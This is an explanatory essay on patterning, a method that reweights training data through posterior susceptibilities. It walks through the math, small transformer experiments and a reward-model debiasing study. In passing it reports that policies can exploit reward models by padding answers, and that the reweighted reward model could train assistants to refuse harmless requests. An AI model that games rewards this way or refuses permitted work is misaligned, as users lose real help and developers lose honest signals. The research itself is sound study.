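Patterning changes the training data so that the next run produces a different model, whereas stopping a run early can only yield a model that the run has already produced. Researchers measure how each training example affects some property of a trained model, calculate which examples should count for more or less, and train again from the start.

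### How a model responds to a change in its data

Researchers call the property an observable. It can be any function of the network's weights, such as the loss on one test set, and they measure its average over the local posterior. The susceptibility of an observable to a training example is the rate at which that average changes as the example counts for more in the training loss. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure for neural networks. The name comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility describes how strongly a material responds to a magnetic field.

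For an exact definition, suppose that a small share $h$ of the emphasis moves from the dataset as a whole to one example $x$. The loss at weights $w$ changes from $L(w)$ to $L(w) + h\,\Delta L(w)$, where $\Delta L(w) = \ell_x(w) - L(w)$ is the loss on that example minus the average loss. Write $\langle\phi\rangle_h$ for the posterior average of the observable $\phi$ after the move. The susceptibility is

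$$\chi_x = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d}{dh}\langle\phi\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0}$$

To measure this directly, a researcher would have to change the data and sample a new posterior for every example in the dataset. A short calculation makes that unnecessary. The posterior density at $w$ is proportional to $e^{-n\beta L(w)}$ times the prior, so the move multiplies it by $e^{-n\beta h\,\Delta L(w)}$, which is about $1 - n\beta h\,\Delta L(w)$ when $h$ is small. Weight settings that do relatively badly on the example lose probability, and those that do relatively well gain it. Once the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, the average of $\phi$ becomes

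$$\langle\phi\rangle_h \approx \langle\phi\rangle - n\beta h\,\big(\langle\phi\,\Delta L\rangle - \langle\phi\rangle\langle\Delta L\rangle\big)$$

The expression in brackets is the covariance of $\phi$ and $\Delta L$, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. Dividing the change by $n\beta h$ gives

$$\chi_x = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi,\ \ell_x - L\big]$$

An invented case with four posterior samples and $n\beta h = 1$ shows this at work.

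| Sample | $\Delta L$ | New relative probability | First observable | Second observable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | +0.1 | 0.9 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | +0.1 | 0.9 | 4 | 3 |
| Average before | | | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Average after | | | 2.4 | 2.5 |

The first observable tends to be high where $\Delta L$ is high. Their covariance is 0.1, so its average falls by 0.1. The second observable has zero covariance with $\Delta L$, so the same shift in probability leaves its average unchanged.

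The researcher runs the SGLD sampler around the trained model and records the observable and the loss on every example of interest at each weight setting the sampler visits. The same set of samples can therefore be used for every training example.

This calculation holds for the posterior of any well-behaved statistical model and does not involve singularities. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) traces the derivative with respect to a single example's weight to a 1996 statistics paper. The calculation also covers some existing methods. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) explains that taking the losses on individual examples as the observables gives a Bayesian form of the influence function, which estimates how a model would change if a training example were added, removed or reweighted.

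The covariances are defined using the loss over the whole data distribution, but a researcher has only a finite dataset. In a second paper, Elliott and Murfet (2026) use singular learning theory to prove that, under certain conditions, covariances computed from the dataset approach the true ones as $n\beta$ grows and $\beta$ shrinks. The theorem applies to the exact posterior, which SGLD only approximates.

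### Choosing what to measure

The theory also guides the choice of observables. Baker and colleagues use the rise in loss when only one attention head's weights vary. The average rise, multiplied by $n\beta$, is the estimate of that head's restricted learning coefficient. The susceptibility of this observable therefore seems to be the rate at which the coefficient changes as an example is weighted more heavily, which is how Wang and Murfet interpret it.

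The two rates differ because the coefficient for new data depends on how much the new loss rises around the solution, while the susceptibility tracks the rise in the old loss. In an appendix, Baker and colleagues derive the link to the coefficient using an observable that itself changes with the data.

The susceptibility can differ from the coefficient's true rate of change even in a quadratic bowl with a single weight. Suppose emphasising an example makes the bowl steeper. The posterior samples then crowd closer to the bottom, so the old loss rises less on average and the susceptibility is negative. But the coefficient is 1/2 however steep the bowl is, so its true rate of change is zero. The estimated coefficient actually goes up slightly, because the sampler's pull towards the trained weights matters less in a steeper bowl. Following the susceptibility to lower the estimate would therefore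 raise it. Real networks are more complicated, so researchers need to check that a change in the data has moved the coefficient in the intended direction.

### Working backwards to the data

Researchers collect the susceptibilities in a matrix $\chi$ with one row for each observable and one column for each training example. If $dh$ lists small changes in how much each example counts, the resulting changes in the observables are

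$$d\mu = \chi\,dh$$

apart from a constant factor. Patterning starts from a desired change $d\mu$ and solves for $dh$. With thousands of examples and only a few observables, infinitely many reweightings would do. Wang and Murfet choose the one with the smallest sum of squares, which disturbs the data least:

$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\text{target}}$$

Here $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the Moore-Penrose pseudo-inverse, a standard substitute for the inverse when a matrix is not square. If no row of $\chi$ is a linear combination of the others, $\chi^{\dagger}$ equals $\chi^{T}(\chi\chi^{T})^{-1}$.

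A case with two solutions and three training examples is small enough to solve by hand. The observables measure the complexity of solutions A and B, and the susceptibilities are

$$\chi = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first example affects only A, the second affects only B, and the third affects both equally. Suppose a developer wants training to find A. Among solutions of equal loss, the posterior favours the simpler one, so the target is to lower A's complexity by 1 and raise B's by 1. The three changes must then satisfy

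$$2h_1 + h_3 = -1, \qquad 2h_2 + h_3 = +1$$

For any choice of $h_3$, these equations fix $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the sum of squares is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac32 h_3^2$. This is smallest when $h_3 = 0$, so the answer is $(-\tfrac12, +\tfrac12, 0)$. If every example started with a weight of 1, the new weights would be 0.5, 1.5 and 1. The third example's weight stays the same because changing it would move both solutions in the same direction.

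The shared example can be useful for a different target. To lower A's complexity by 1 and leave B's unchanged, the developer could reduce only the first example's weight, by 1/2. The pseudo-inverse instead gives $(-\tfrac{5}{12}, +\tfrac{1}{12}, -\tfrac16)$. This solution also reduces the shared example's weight, and it slightly increases the second example's weight to cancel the effect on B. The sum of the squared changes falls from 0.25 to about 0.21.

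In the first case, the answer is proportional to B's row minus A's row, which Wang and Murfet call the susceptibility gap. With two observables and opposite targets, this shortcut is exact whenever the two rows have equal length, so a researcher can skip the inversion and look for the examples with the largest gaps.

Some targets cannot be reached. If two observables respond identically to every example, no reweighting can separate them, and the formula returns the closest available compromise. Weak responses are also a problem because the pseudo-inverse divides by them. If the true response to some pattern in the data is 0.02 and the sampler estimates it as 0.01, the prescribed change is twice as large as it should be. Wang and colleagues repeat a warning that the pseudo-inverse of a good estimate of $\chi$ need not be a good estimate of the true pseudo-inverse. Adding a small constant before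 inverting fixes this but slightly changes the answer being estimated.

The equation also holds only for small changes. In the first worked case, doubling the target would remove the first example, and tripling it would require a negative weight. The susceptibilities describe the neighbourhood of an existing model, but the developer then trains a new one from random weights. Wang and Murfet tested whether the method still works for a newly trained model on two small problems.

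### Strengthening and suppressing a circuit

The first problem uses the 3-million-parameter language model whose training stages researchers had already studied. It has two layers of eight attention heads. The target is its induction circuit, in which the induction heads work with heads in the first layer to copy a name or technical term from earlier in the text.

Wang and Murfet measured 16 susceptibilities for each token in a large sample of the training text, one per head. Baker and colleagues had earlier found that susceptibilities hardly correlate with the loss on a token or with the effect of switching off a head, so they don't just use more computation to give the same information as those simpler measurements. Most of the variation in susceptibilities is common to all the heads. In the original model, a single pattern of response accounts for 95.8% of the variation. The second-largest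 pattern accounts for only 2.2%, but it separates repeated sequences from other text. In a medical abstract, for instance, rare biological terms stand out on this pattern only from their second appearance onward.

When the goal is to strengthen or weaken only one such pattern, the pseudo-inverse reduces to reweighting tokens by how strongly they show it, so Wang and Murfet didn't have to invert the matrix. They gave the tokens that stood out most as repeated sequences a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 in the training loss, left most ordinary tokens at 1, and gave those in between intermediate weights. They trained four models with different random seeds for each of the four settings.

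The results all went in the predicted direction. With a weight of 0, the induction circuit hardly formed. With weights of 2 and 4, it formed earlier than normal, and its heads attended more strongly to the earlier occurrence. Models trained normally usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with a weight of 4 often had three.

As a side effect, removing the repeated sequences altered the heads' responses to numbers, opening brackets and parts of words. A stronger induction circuit also did not lower the loss on the original training distribution. The normally weighted model had the lowest loss and the model trained with a weight of 0 had the highest, in a comparison of one seed per setting.

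This is a weak test of the patterning equation. A token with a weight of 0 contributes nothing to the loss, so training doesn't reward the model for predicting it. Even without the equation, we would expect a network to learn copying slowly if it is never rewarded for it. Baker and colleagues also define an induction pattern by a rule that a short program can check. Roughly, a pair of tokens must occur twice in the same text, and the second token must follow the first less than 5% of the time in general. A researcher could have used this rule to choose which tokens to reweight, without measuring susceptibilities. Wang and Murfet did not compare the two approaches.

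The program would also have needed far less computation. Wang and Murfet count computation in forward passes, each of which runs the network once on a sample. Training the model took about 15 million passes, and measuring enough susceptibilities for the experiment took about 7.7 billion, roughly 500 times as many. They measured only enough text for about 4,000 training steps, and repeated it to train for about 20,000.

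They expect measurement to take less compute relative to training as models get larger. If developers enlarge the dataset in proportion to the model, training compute grows with the square of the model's size, while the compute needed to measure a fixed number of tokens grows only in proportion to it. Measuring that many tokens for a model 1,000 times larger would therefore take about half as much compute as training it. But the dataset would also be 1,000 times larger, so the measurements would cover a thousandth of the share of the data that they cover now. Measuring the same share would again take about 500 times as much compute as training. Wang and Murfet suggest that a second model could learn to predict susceptibilities, which would avoid measuring each token, but they have not yet tried it.

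The measurements would be more useful if they revealed a pattern that nobody had a rule for. The analysis that found the second pattern of response used no information about induction, but researchers could interpret the pattern because they already knew that induction circuits exist and had standard ways of recognising them.

### Choosing between two bracket rules

The second problem is harder, because the aim is to control which of two rules a network learns when both fit the training data perfectly. Wang and Murfet took the task from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), where small transformers learn to sort strings of brackets into valid and invalid ones.

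Both rules can be checked by reading a string from left to right and keeping a count that goes up by one at each opening bracket and down by one at each closing bracket. Under the Nested rule, a string is valid if the count never drops below zero and ends at zero. Under the Equal-Count rule, the count only has to end at zero. The string `(())` satisfies both rules and `()))` satisfies neither, but `)(` satisfies Equal-Count and not Nested.

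Li and colleagues left every string like `)(` out of the training data, so a network could score perfectly in training with either rule. They then tested the networks on 1,000 of the missing strings. The test counts "invalid" as the right answer for every string, as Nested requires, so a network that has learned Nested scores close to 1 and one that has learned Equal-Count scores close to 0. Networks trained on the same data learned different rules, depending on factors such as their random starting weights.

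Both solutions have practically zero training loss, so by the free energy formula, the learning coefficient determines which one is favored. Wang and Murfet tried to raise the coefficient of one solution relative to the other, using only strings on which the two rules agree. From a set of 30 networks, they took the three with the highest test scores and the three with the lowest, and measured each network's susceptibility to 1,024 training strings. They then looked at the strings for which susceptibility differed most between the two groups.

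The strings at one extreme would be properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in `(())))`. Judging by the susceptibilities, adding more of them should raise the coefficient of Nested. At the other extreme, some of the strings were valid but had no pattern that the researchers could make out, so they concentrated on the invalid ones. In these, the numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by two, and the running count tends to spend more steps below zero than above it, as in `))()`. Adding more of these should raise the coefficient of Equal-Count.

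Wang and Murfet wrote a rule for each kind, generated new strings that satisfied it, and built two altered datasets. The original has 100,000 valid and 100,000 invalid strings. To make Almost Nested, they removed 36,600 invalid strings and added two copies each of 18,300 new ones. To make Almost Equal, they removed 67,100 and added four copies each of 19,000 new ones. They then trained 100 networks on each of the three datasets, combining 10 random seeds with 10 orderings of the data.

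| Training data | Predicted effect on the coefficients | Measured effect | Mean accuracy on the test strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | | 0.310 |
| Almost Nested | Rises for Nested | Rose for Nested, hardly changed for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| Almost Equal | Rises for Equal-Count | Fell for both, much more for Nested | 0.497 |

With Almost Nested, the coefficient rose where it should have and all 100 networks learned Equal-Count, as planned. A developer could not have used training accuracy alone to distinguish these networks from ones that had learned Nested.

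Almost Equal also moved the networks towards Nested, as intended, but not by the predicted mechanism. The researchers chose its strings to make Equal-Count more complex. But when they measured 15 of the original networks on the new data, Equal-Count's coefficient had fallen slightly. Nested's had fallen much further, so the difference between the two still shifted in favour of Nested.

### What the unexpected mechanism means for the theory

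For patterning to work, susceptibilities must predict how a change in the data alters the coefficients, and the coefficients must predict which solution training finds. The bracket experiment supports the second prediction more than the first.

On both altered datasets, the networks moved towards the solution whose coefficient had fallen relative to the other's. Both coefficients fell on Almost Equal, but this is consistent with internal model selection, which depends only on the difference between them. Two correct predictions are modest evidence, because two random guesses about the direction would both be right a quarter of the time.

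The susceptibilities correctly predicted the change in the coefficients for Almost Nested but gave the wrong sign for Almost Equal. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data were too large for an equation that assumes tiny ones, which is plausible because they removed two thirds of the invalid strings. The mismatch between the susceptibility and the coefficient's true rate of change, as in the one-weight bowl, could also have contributed. A third possibility is that the new strings differed from the ones the researchers had measured, because the new strings satisfied a hand-written rule and included no counterpart to the extreme valid strings. Adding the new strings gradually and measuring the coefficients at each step would help to separate these explanations. If the coefficient of Equal-Count rose at first and fell only later, the size of the change would explain the wrong sign.

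The unexpected changes happened to favour the intended rule here. If the coefficient of Equal-Count had fallen further than that of Nested, the free energy formula would have predicted a shift towards Equal-Count, the wrong rule. Anyone using the method could catch such a reversal by measuring the coefficients on the altered data before retraining, provided that the estimates are accurate enough.

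The size of the shift is also hard to reconcile with the free energy formula. With 200,000 training examples, widening the difference between the coefficients by just 1 should multiply the odds by 200,000. The formula predicts that in most cases nearly all networks will learn the same solution. That happened with Almost Nested, but the networks were divided on the original data and remained so on Almost Equal. If mean accuracy roughly equals the share of networks that learned Nested, the odds of Nested only about doubled, which corresponds to a change of about 0.06 in the difference between the coefficients. The formula gives Bayesian odds, which gradient descent need not follow. For now, a developer can use the coefficients to predict at most the direction of a shift.

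Wang and Murfet offer a simpler reason why Almost Nested had the larger effect. Of 100,000 random strings, about 500 fit its rule and about 3,700 fit the rule for Almost Equal, so the original data contained fewer Almost Nested examples, and adding more of them made a bigger difference. This explanation is sensible, but they gave it after seeing the result and did not derive it from the patterning equation.

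### Whether a person could have designed the same data

A person could probably have thought of Almost Equal without using a posterior. Its strings have opening and closing bracket counts that differ by two, the smallest nonzero difference possible in a string of even length. A network that relies on counting has to count precisely to reject them, while one that checks whether the running count drops below zero can often reject them after a few brackets. Adding many such strings therefore makes counting harder to learn and favors checking for drops, although nobody has tested whether this is the real cause.

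Adding Almost Nested strings, which break the nesting rule only at the very end, eliminated Nested in the experiment. This effect is less obvious, because someone who wanted networks to learn Nested might well add these strings, expecting networks to learn the rule more thoroughly from near misses. The susceptibilities gave the right direction where intuition could easily have been wrong, which is the experiment's best evidence that the measurements were useful.

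Trial and error could have given the same answer, because the networks are small. A researcher could think of several kinds of near miss, train a few networks on each, and use the held-out strings to test which rule they learned. Wang and Murfet needed the same test to find networks that had learned each rule. A developer with those strings could also add some of them to the training data with the correct labels. Wang and Murfet ruled this out because they wanted to show that data on which both rules agree can still determine which one a network learns.

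Wang and Murfet also did much of the experiment's design work themselves. The equation assigns a weight to every training string, but they never used those weights in training. They inspected the extreme strings, set aside the ones they could not interpret, wrote rules for the rest, and decided how many strings to add and remove. The experiment therefore tests their interpretation of the measurements as well as the measurements.

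In two smaller checks on the language model, the researchers designed the data by hand, without the patterning equation. A map of the model's susceptibilities helped them decide what to change. It had shown a separate region for long runs of spaces, and when they shortened those runs in the training text and retrained the model, the region lost its shape. They then replaced about half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50 brackets, and a similar region for brackets appeared.

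A fairer comparison would give several people the bracket task and both rules but no susceptibilities, ask them to design datasets, and train 100 networks on each dataset. A second control could select strings automatically using a measure that takes little compute, such as their loss early in training. Wang and Murfet report neither comparison. Their results show that susceptibilities can lead researchers to effective training data, but not that they work better than careful thought or a simple search. Wang and colleagues later applied patterning to a reward model with 9 billion parameters, this time without hand-written rules, and calculated the weight of every training example directly from the pseudo-inverse.

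## Removing style bias from a 9-billion-parameter reward model

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues at Resolution published the first use of patterning on a practical problem. They worked on a reward model, which scores responses so that developers can train other models to write higher-scoring ones. They reweighted its training data to stop it from favouring long, heavily formatted answers, and partly succeeded. However, they used losses on a benchmark to guide the reweighting and never measured a learning coefficient.

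### Why reward models favour long answers

A reward model learns from preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt, a response that someone chose and a response that they rejected. The model gives each response a score. If the chosen response scores $f$ points more than the rejected one, the model assigns the choice a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}$$

and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. A model that scores both responses equally has a loss of 0.69 on the pair. If it puts the chosen response ahead by 2 points, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13.

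Earlier research that Wang and colleagues cite found that people chose the longer response in 56 to 63% of pairs in public preference datasets. Length is therefore a weak clue to what people prefer, but reward models trained on this data rely on it heavily. A language model trained with such a reward model can raise its score by padding its answers.

The benchmark RM-Bench separates style from correctness. Each of its 1,327 prompts has a correct and an incorrect response, each written in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the Easy comparisons, the correct response has the richer style. In the Normal ones the styles match, and in the Hard ones the incorrect response has the richer style. A reward model that ignored style would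 do equally well on all three.

### From a benchmark to a weight for every pair

Wang and colleagues followed five steps:

1. They trained a reward model, starting from Google's open model Gemma 2 9B Instruct, on the public Skywork preference dataset.
2. They ran the SGLD sampler around the trained weights and recorded 400 weight settings. At each one, they measured the loss on 74,508 training pairs and on the three RM-Bench splits.
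3. From the covariances, they estimated how each split's average loss would respond if a given pair counted for more.
4. They set a target for the three losses and used the pseudo-inverse to turn it into one weight per pair.
5. They trained a new reward model from the same starting point on the reweighted pairs.

The target was $(2, -1, -2)$, which means raising the loss on Easy and lowering it on Normal and Hard. The loss on Easy has to rise because style helps the model there, and a model that stops relying on style loses that help.

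Most of the resulting weights were between 0.4 and 1.5, and 5.3% were negative. Ordinary training cannot use a negative weight, so the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs and made the weight positive, which only approximates what the equation prescribes. The swap multiplies the intended gradient by $e^f$, where $f$ is the model's score for the originally chosen response minus its score for the other. The gradient is therefore about seven times too large when the model prefers the originally chosen response by 2 points, and about seven times too small once it prefers the other by 2 points.

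The equation also assumes small changes, but the strength the researchers used corresponded to the Easy loss rising by about 2 and the Hard loss falling by about 2. A loss cannot go below zero, and guessing gives a loss of only 0.69, so nobody could expect the model to change by that much. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the theory supplies only a direction here. They chose the target and the strength by trying several combinations, and they regard the direction's usefulness at full strength as an experimental finding that the theory does not guarantee.

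The results depend heavily on this choice. With the target $(4, -1, -2)$ at a lower strength, the equation required a fall in the Hard loss only 40% as large as at full strength, but Hard accuracy still rose by 9.2 percentage points, about two thirds of the full-strength gain. Accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, hardly changed.

### Less bias, or a trade between splits

At full strength, Hard accuracy rose by about as much as Easy accuracy fell. The table gives averages over five random seeds, with standard errors for the changes.

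| Measure | Original data (%) | Reweighted data (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | −14.0 ± 1.4 |
| Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | −1.5 ± 0.4 |
| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | +14.2 ± 1.2 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | −0.4 ± 0.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | −1.4 ± 0.4 |

A gain on Hard alone would mean little. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *SteerRM*. They took the average difference between a reward model's internal activations on Markdown and plain versions of the same text, and subtracted it from the activations whenever the model scored a response. In one model, Hard accuracy rose from 47.3% to 81.5%, but Easy accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8%. The correction had damaged the model's ability to judge responses and left it favouring the plainer one.

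Wang and colleagues' result is better than that, because the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17 while accuracy on Normal, where style cannot help, fell only slightly. The reward model became less biased on average but no better at recognising correct answers. A developer who uses it to rank a fixed set of responses that resembles RM-Bench as a whole therefore gains nothing. But a smaller bias could matter more than average accuracy when the reward model is used to train another model, because training pushes that model toward whatever the reward model overrates.

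There are also large differences between subjects that the average doesn't show. The next table gives Easy accuracy minus Hard accuracy, which is positive when the model favours the richer style and negative when it favours the plainer one.

| Subject | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 60.6 | −0.4 |
| Maths | 67.3 | 42.1 |
| Code | 43.9 | 43.8 |
| Harmful prompts, which the model should refuse | 2.2 | −7.0 |
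| Harmless prompts that sound alarming | 21.4 | −36.9 |

In chat, the overall preference for rich style disappeared. Accuracy was about 66% on both Easy and Hard but 74% on Normal, so differences in style probably still affected the scores, but not in a consistent direction. On harmless prompts, the bias reversed and became larger than before.

On code, Hard accuracy barely changed, rising by 0.3 points with a standard error of 1.3. One likely reason is that reweighting can only strengthen or weaken lessons that the training data already contain, and the data contained little that would help on code. The Skywork dataset includes 8,304 pairs that other researchers had built specifically to counter style bias. Giving these pairs more weight should widen the difference between the Easy and Hard losses in the intended direction in chat, but Wang and colleagues estimate that the effect on code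 is only about a sixth as large.

With better data, a reward model of this size can do well on both the Easy and Hard splits, without giving up accuracy on one to gain it on the other. Wang and colleagues reproduce published scores for a later Skywork reward model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, whose developers curated 26 million preference pairs. It scores 97.0% on Easy and 86.5% on Hard. Collecting and checking that many pairs is expensive, though, and patterning could be applied on top of it.

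### Tracing a failure to 2,112 training pairs

The worst side effect was a loss of accuracy on 157 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. For these prompts, the correct response answers the question and the incorrect one refuses. Accuracy on the Easy comparisons fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. An assistant trained with this reward model might learn to refuse reasonable requests.

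Wang and colleagues suspected that the method had treated helpful answers as padded, because a real answer is usually much longer than a refusal. To check, they searched the training data for typical refusal phrases, such as "I cannot help". They found 3,466 pairs in which only the rejected response was a refusal. These pairs had an average weight of 0.51, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset.

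The effect was strongest in the 2,112 pairs whose chosen response was more than twice as long as the refusal. Their average weight was 0.27, and more than a quarter of the weights were negative. After the label swap, nearly 600 of these pairs taught the model to prefer a short refusal to a full answer.

Length explains only part of this. The researchers looked at 10,153 other pairs in which the chosen response was also more than twice as long but the rejected one was not a refusal. Those pairs had an average weight of 0.56, which accounts for about 60% of the difference from the average. The rest seems specific to refusals. Nearly all of the 2,112 pairs came from harmless prompts with alarming wording in WildGuard, one source within the Skywork data. They were the closest match in the training data to the benchmark prompts on which the model had failed.

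The researchers then set the weights of these pairs back to 1, left every other weight alone and retrained the model with five seeds. The model kept its gain on Hard, and its drop on harmless prompts shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, so about two thirds of the drop had come from these pairs, which make up less than 3% of the data.

They also tried to prevent the problem with a more detailed target. They used fifteen losses instead of three, one for each split in each of the five subjects. For each subject, the target was to raise the Easy loss, lower the Hard loss by the same amount and hold the Normal loss steady.

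| Accuracy (%) | Original data | Three-part target | Three-part target, 2,112 weights reset | Fifteen-part target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts, Easy | 96.3 | 52.2 | 83.0 | 94.6 |
| All subjects, Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 76.7 | 82.0 |
| All subjects, Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 57.0 | 52.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

The fifteen-part target almost removed the side effect and raised overall RM-Bench accuracy by 1.7 points. But it lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points, three times as much as the simpler target did. It still did little for code, although the researchers had given code the largest share of the target. Hard accuracy on code rose by 2.1 points, with a standard error of 2.2.

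The weights might explain the drop in accuracy on RewardBench 2. With the finer target, 18.1% of the weights were negative, so the researchers reversed the preference in about 13,500 pairs. The method also reduced the weight of a group of pairs that look useful, about 30% of the data. In these pairs, the rejected response often contains obvious nonsense. Learning from them lowers the loss on almost every part of RM-Bench, but it lowers the Easy loss most, which the target penalised. Nobody has tested whether restoring these pairs' weight would recover the lost accuracy.

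This diagnosis is the most practical part of the study. A developer who sees that a reward model has become worse at something can look up which training pairs the method changed, form a hypothesis and test it by retraining. The diagnosis is less impressive as foresight, because the method itself caused the failure and the researchers noticed it because RM-Bench scores harmless prompts separately. Their initial guess about refusals and length was sensible, but a person could have made it without any weights.

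### Reusing the weights on other models

Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 chips, which are among Nvidia's most powerful. It meant evaluating each of the 74,508 pairs at 400 weight settings, or about 30 million evaluations, whereas ordinary training goes through each pair once. The developer also has to retrain the reward model for every target.

Wang and colleagues spread this computation over several models by reusing the weights from the 9-billion-parameter model to train others. The table compares the results with those of SteerRM, the closest published method, which needs no retraining.

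| Method | Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterning, three-part | Gemma 2 9B | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 |
| Patterning, fifteen-part | Gemma 2 9B | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 |
| Patterning, reused three-part weights | Gemma 2 27B | −16.0 | −1.3 | +13.6 | −1.2 |
| Patterning, reused three-part weights | Gemma 2 2B | −17.7 | −1.3 | +16.0 | −1.0 |
| SteerRM | Gemma 2 2B | −4.3 | −0.1 | +5.7 | +0.4 |
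| Patterning, reused three-part weights | Llama 3.1 8B | −2.1 | −0.3 | +2.8 | +0.1 |
| SteerRM | Skywork, on Llama 3.1 8B | −5.0 | −0.8 | +9.2 | +1.2 |
| SteerRM, features chosen from RM-Bench | Skywork, on Llama 3.1 8B | −6.9 | −0.5 | +13.2 | +2.0 |
| SteerRM | Tulu 3, on Llama 3.1 8B | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 | +1.6 |

Within the Gemma 2 family, the reused weights worked about as well as they had on the original model, though the smaller model lost 3.2 points on RewardBench 2 and the larger one lost 2.2. A developer could therefore compute weights on a small model and apply them to a large one. On Llama, the gain on Hard was only 2.8 points (standard error 1.6), and the fifteen-part weights did worse, gaining 1.9 points on Hard and losing 4.8 on RewardBench 2.

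The transfer is convenient, but it complicates the theoretical explanation. Susceptibilities describe the surroundings of one trained solution. If the resulting weights work equally well for models with three times as many parameters, or fewer than a quarter as many, much of what they capture must come from the data or from how Gemma models respond to it. A method that needs less compute might find the same thing.

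### Comparing patterning with simpler methods

Sun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They wrote 500 pairs of responses with identical wording, one in Markdown and one in plain text, and found the ten features that most consistently distinguished the two versions. They set these features to zero whenever the reward model scored a response. Across six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, Hard accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points and Easy accuracy fell by 5.1.

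The fifteen-part target and SteerRM on Tulu 3 produced almost identical results on RM-Bench, although the fifteen-part target took about 2,000 GPU-hours and a retraining run and SteerRM took neither. On the Skywork model, SteerRM's gain on Hard rose from 9.2 to 13.2 points when Sun and colleagues chose the features using responses from RM-Bench. That result is the fairer comparison with patterning, which also used RM-Bench to choose its intervention, and Easy accuracy fell less than it did with the three-part target. However, the two groups worked with different reward models, and Sun and colleagues did not report RewardBench 2, so SteerRM may have done harm that RM-Bench doesn't measure, as happened in Wang and colleagues' experiment. SteerRM's largest gains on Hard came when Sun and colleagues applied features found on the Skywork model to other reward models, but those gains came with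 large losses on Easy. On Tulu 3, Hard accuracy rose by 28.4 points while Easy accuracy fell by 37.7.

SteerRM needs a suitable autoencoder already trained for the underlying model, and pairs of responses that differ only in the unwanted property. Such pairs are easy to write for Markdown, and Sun and colleagues also made them for politeness. Patterning needs only a benchmark whose losses reflect the problem, so in principle it can target a bias that nobody knows how to isolate in a pair of responses.

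The researchers also tested an even simpler method, which gives less weight to pairs in which the chosen response is longer. Reweighting by length alone raised Hard accuracy by 30 points but lowered Easy accuracy by 41 and RewardBench 2 accuracy by 9.4, so they conclude that a crude correction for length cannot reproduce their result. Length had the strongest correlation with the patterning weights of any surface feature they checked, but it was only −0.23. Formatting added almost nothing once they compared pairs of similar length.

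This control is too strong to be conclusive. Its formula gave a weight of about −1.5 to a pair whose chosen response was one standard deviation longer than usual, and about 3.4 to a pair whose chosen response was one standard deviation shorter. Most of the weights that patterning produced were far less extreme. The researchers tried several strengths for patterning but only one for length, and they acknowledge that a weaker length control might give an acceptable trade-off. A developer should try that before using 2,000 GPU-hours on patterning.

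### What a fixed benchmark cannot show

The researchers chose the weights to change a target, the losses on RM-Bench's 1,327 prompts, and then measured accuracy on the same prompts. The reported gains could therefore be larger than the gains on new prompts, although the problem is limited because the reward model never trained on the RM-Bench prompts directly. RewardBench 2 provides a partial check. The researchers didn't use its prompts to compute the weights, but they did look at its results when choosing the target and strength. They could have avoided this problem by computing the weights from half of the RM-Bench prompts and testing on the other half.

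A deeper problem would remain even with fresh prompts. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that removing one bias from a reward model can push the models trained against it towards another. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning with a penalty for length, its average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170. But it also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its score on a multiple-choice test did not change.

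They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can rule this out, because the result of training depends on both the reward model and the tendencies of the language model it trains. If that model's short answers tend to be overconfident, rewarding brevity will also reward overconfidence. Lamparth and colleagues construct four starting models for which the same correction to the same reward model gives identical benchmark results. The correction succeeds with one model, succeeds with a side effect with another, shifts the bias elsewhere with the third, and overcorrects with the fourth. Their proof covers accuracy on RM-Bench and the headline score of RewardBench 2, the only two benchmarks on which Wang and colleagues report results.

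Patterning is not unusual in lacking evidence that it removed a bias cleanly. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods and found that none had the evidence needed to show this. When they retested the correction from *One Bias After Another* (2026), which Fein and Lamparth had helped to develop, it made results worse for one of five reward models. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model to train at least two different language models, or to select from their responses, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. Wang and colleagues tested only the reward model. They suggest defining future targets by the behaviour of the language model trained with it, which would bring the method closer to what developers care about.

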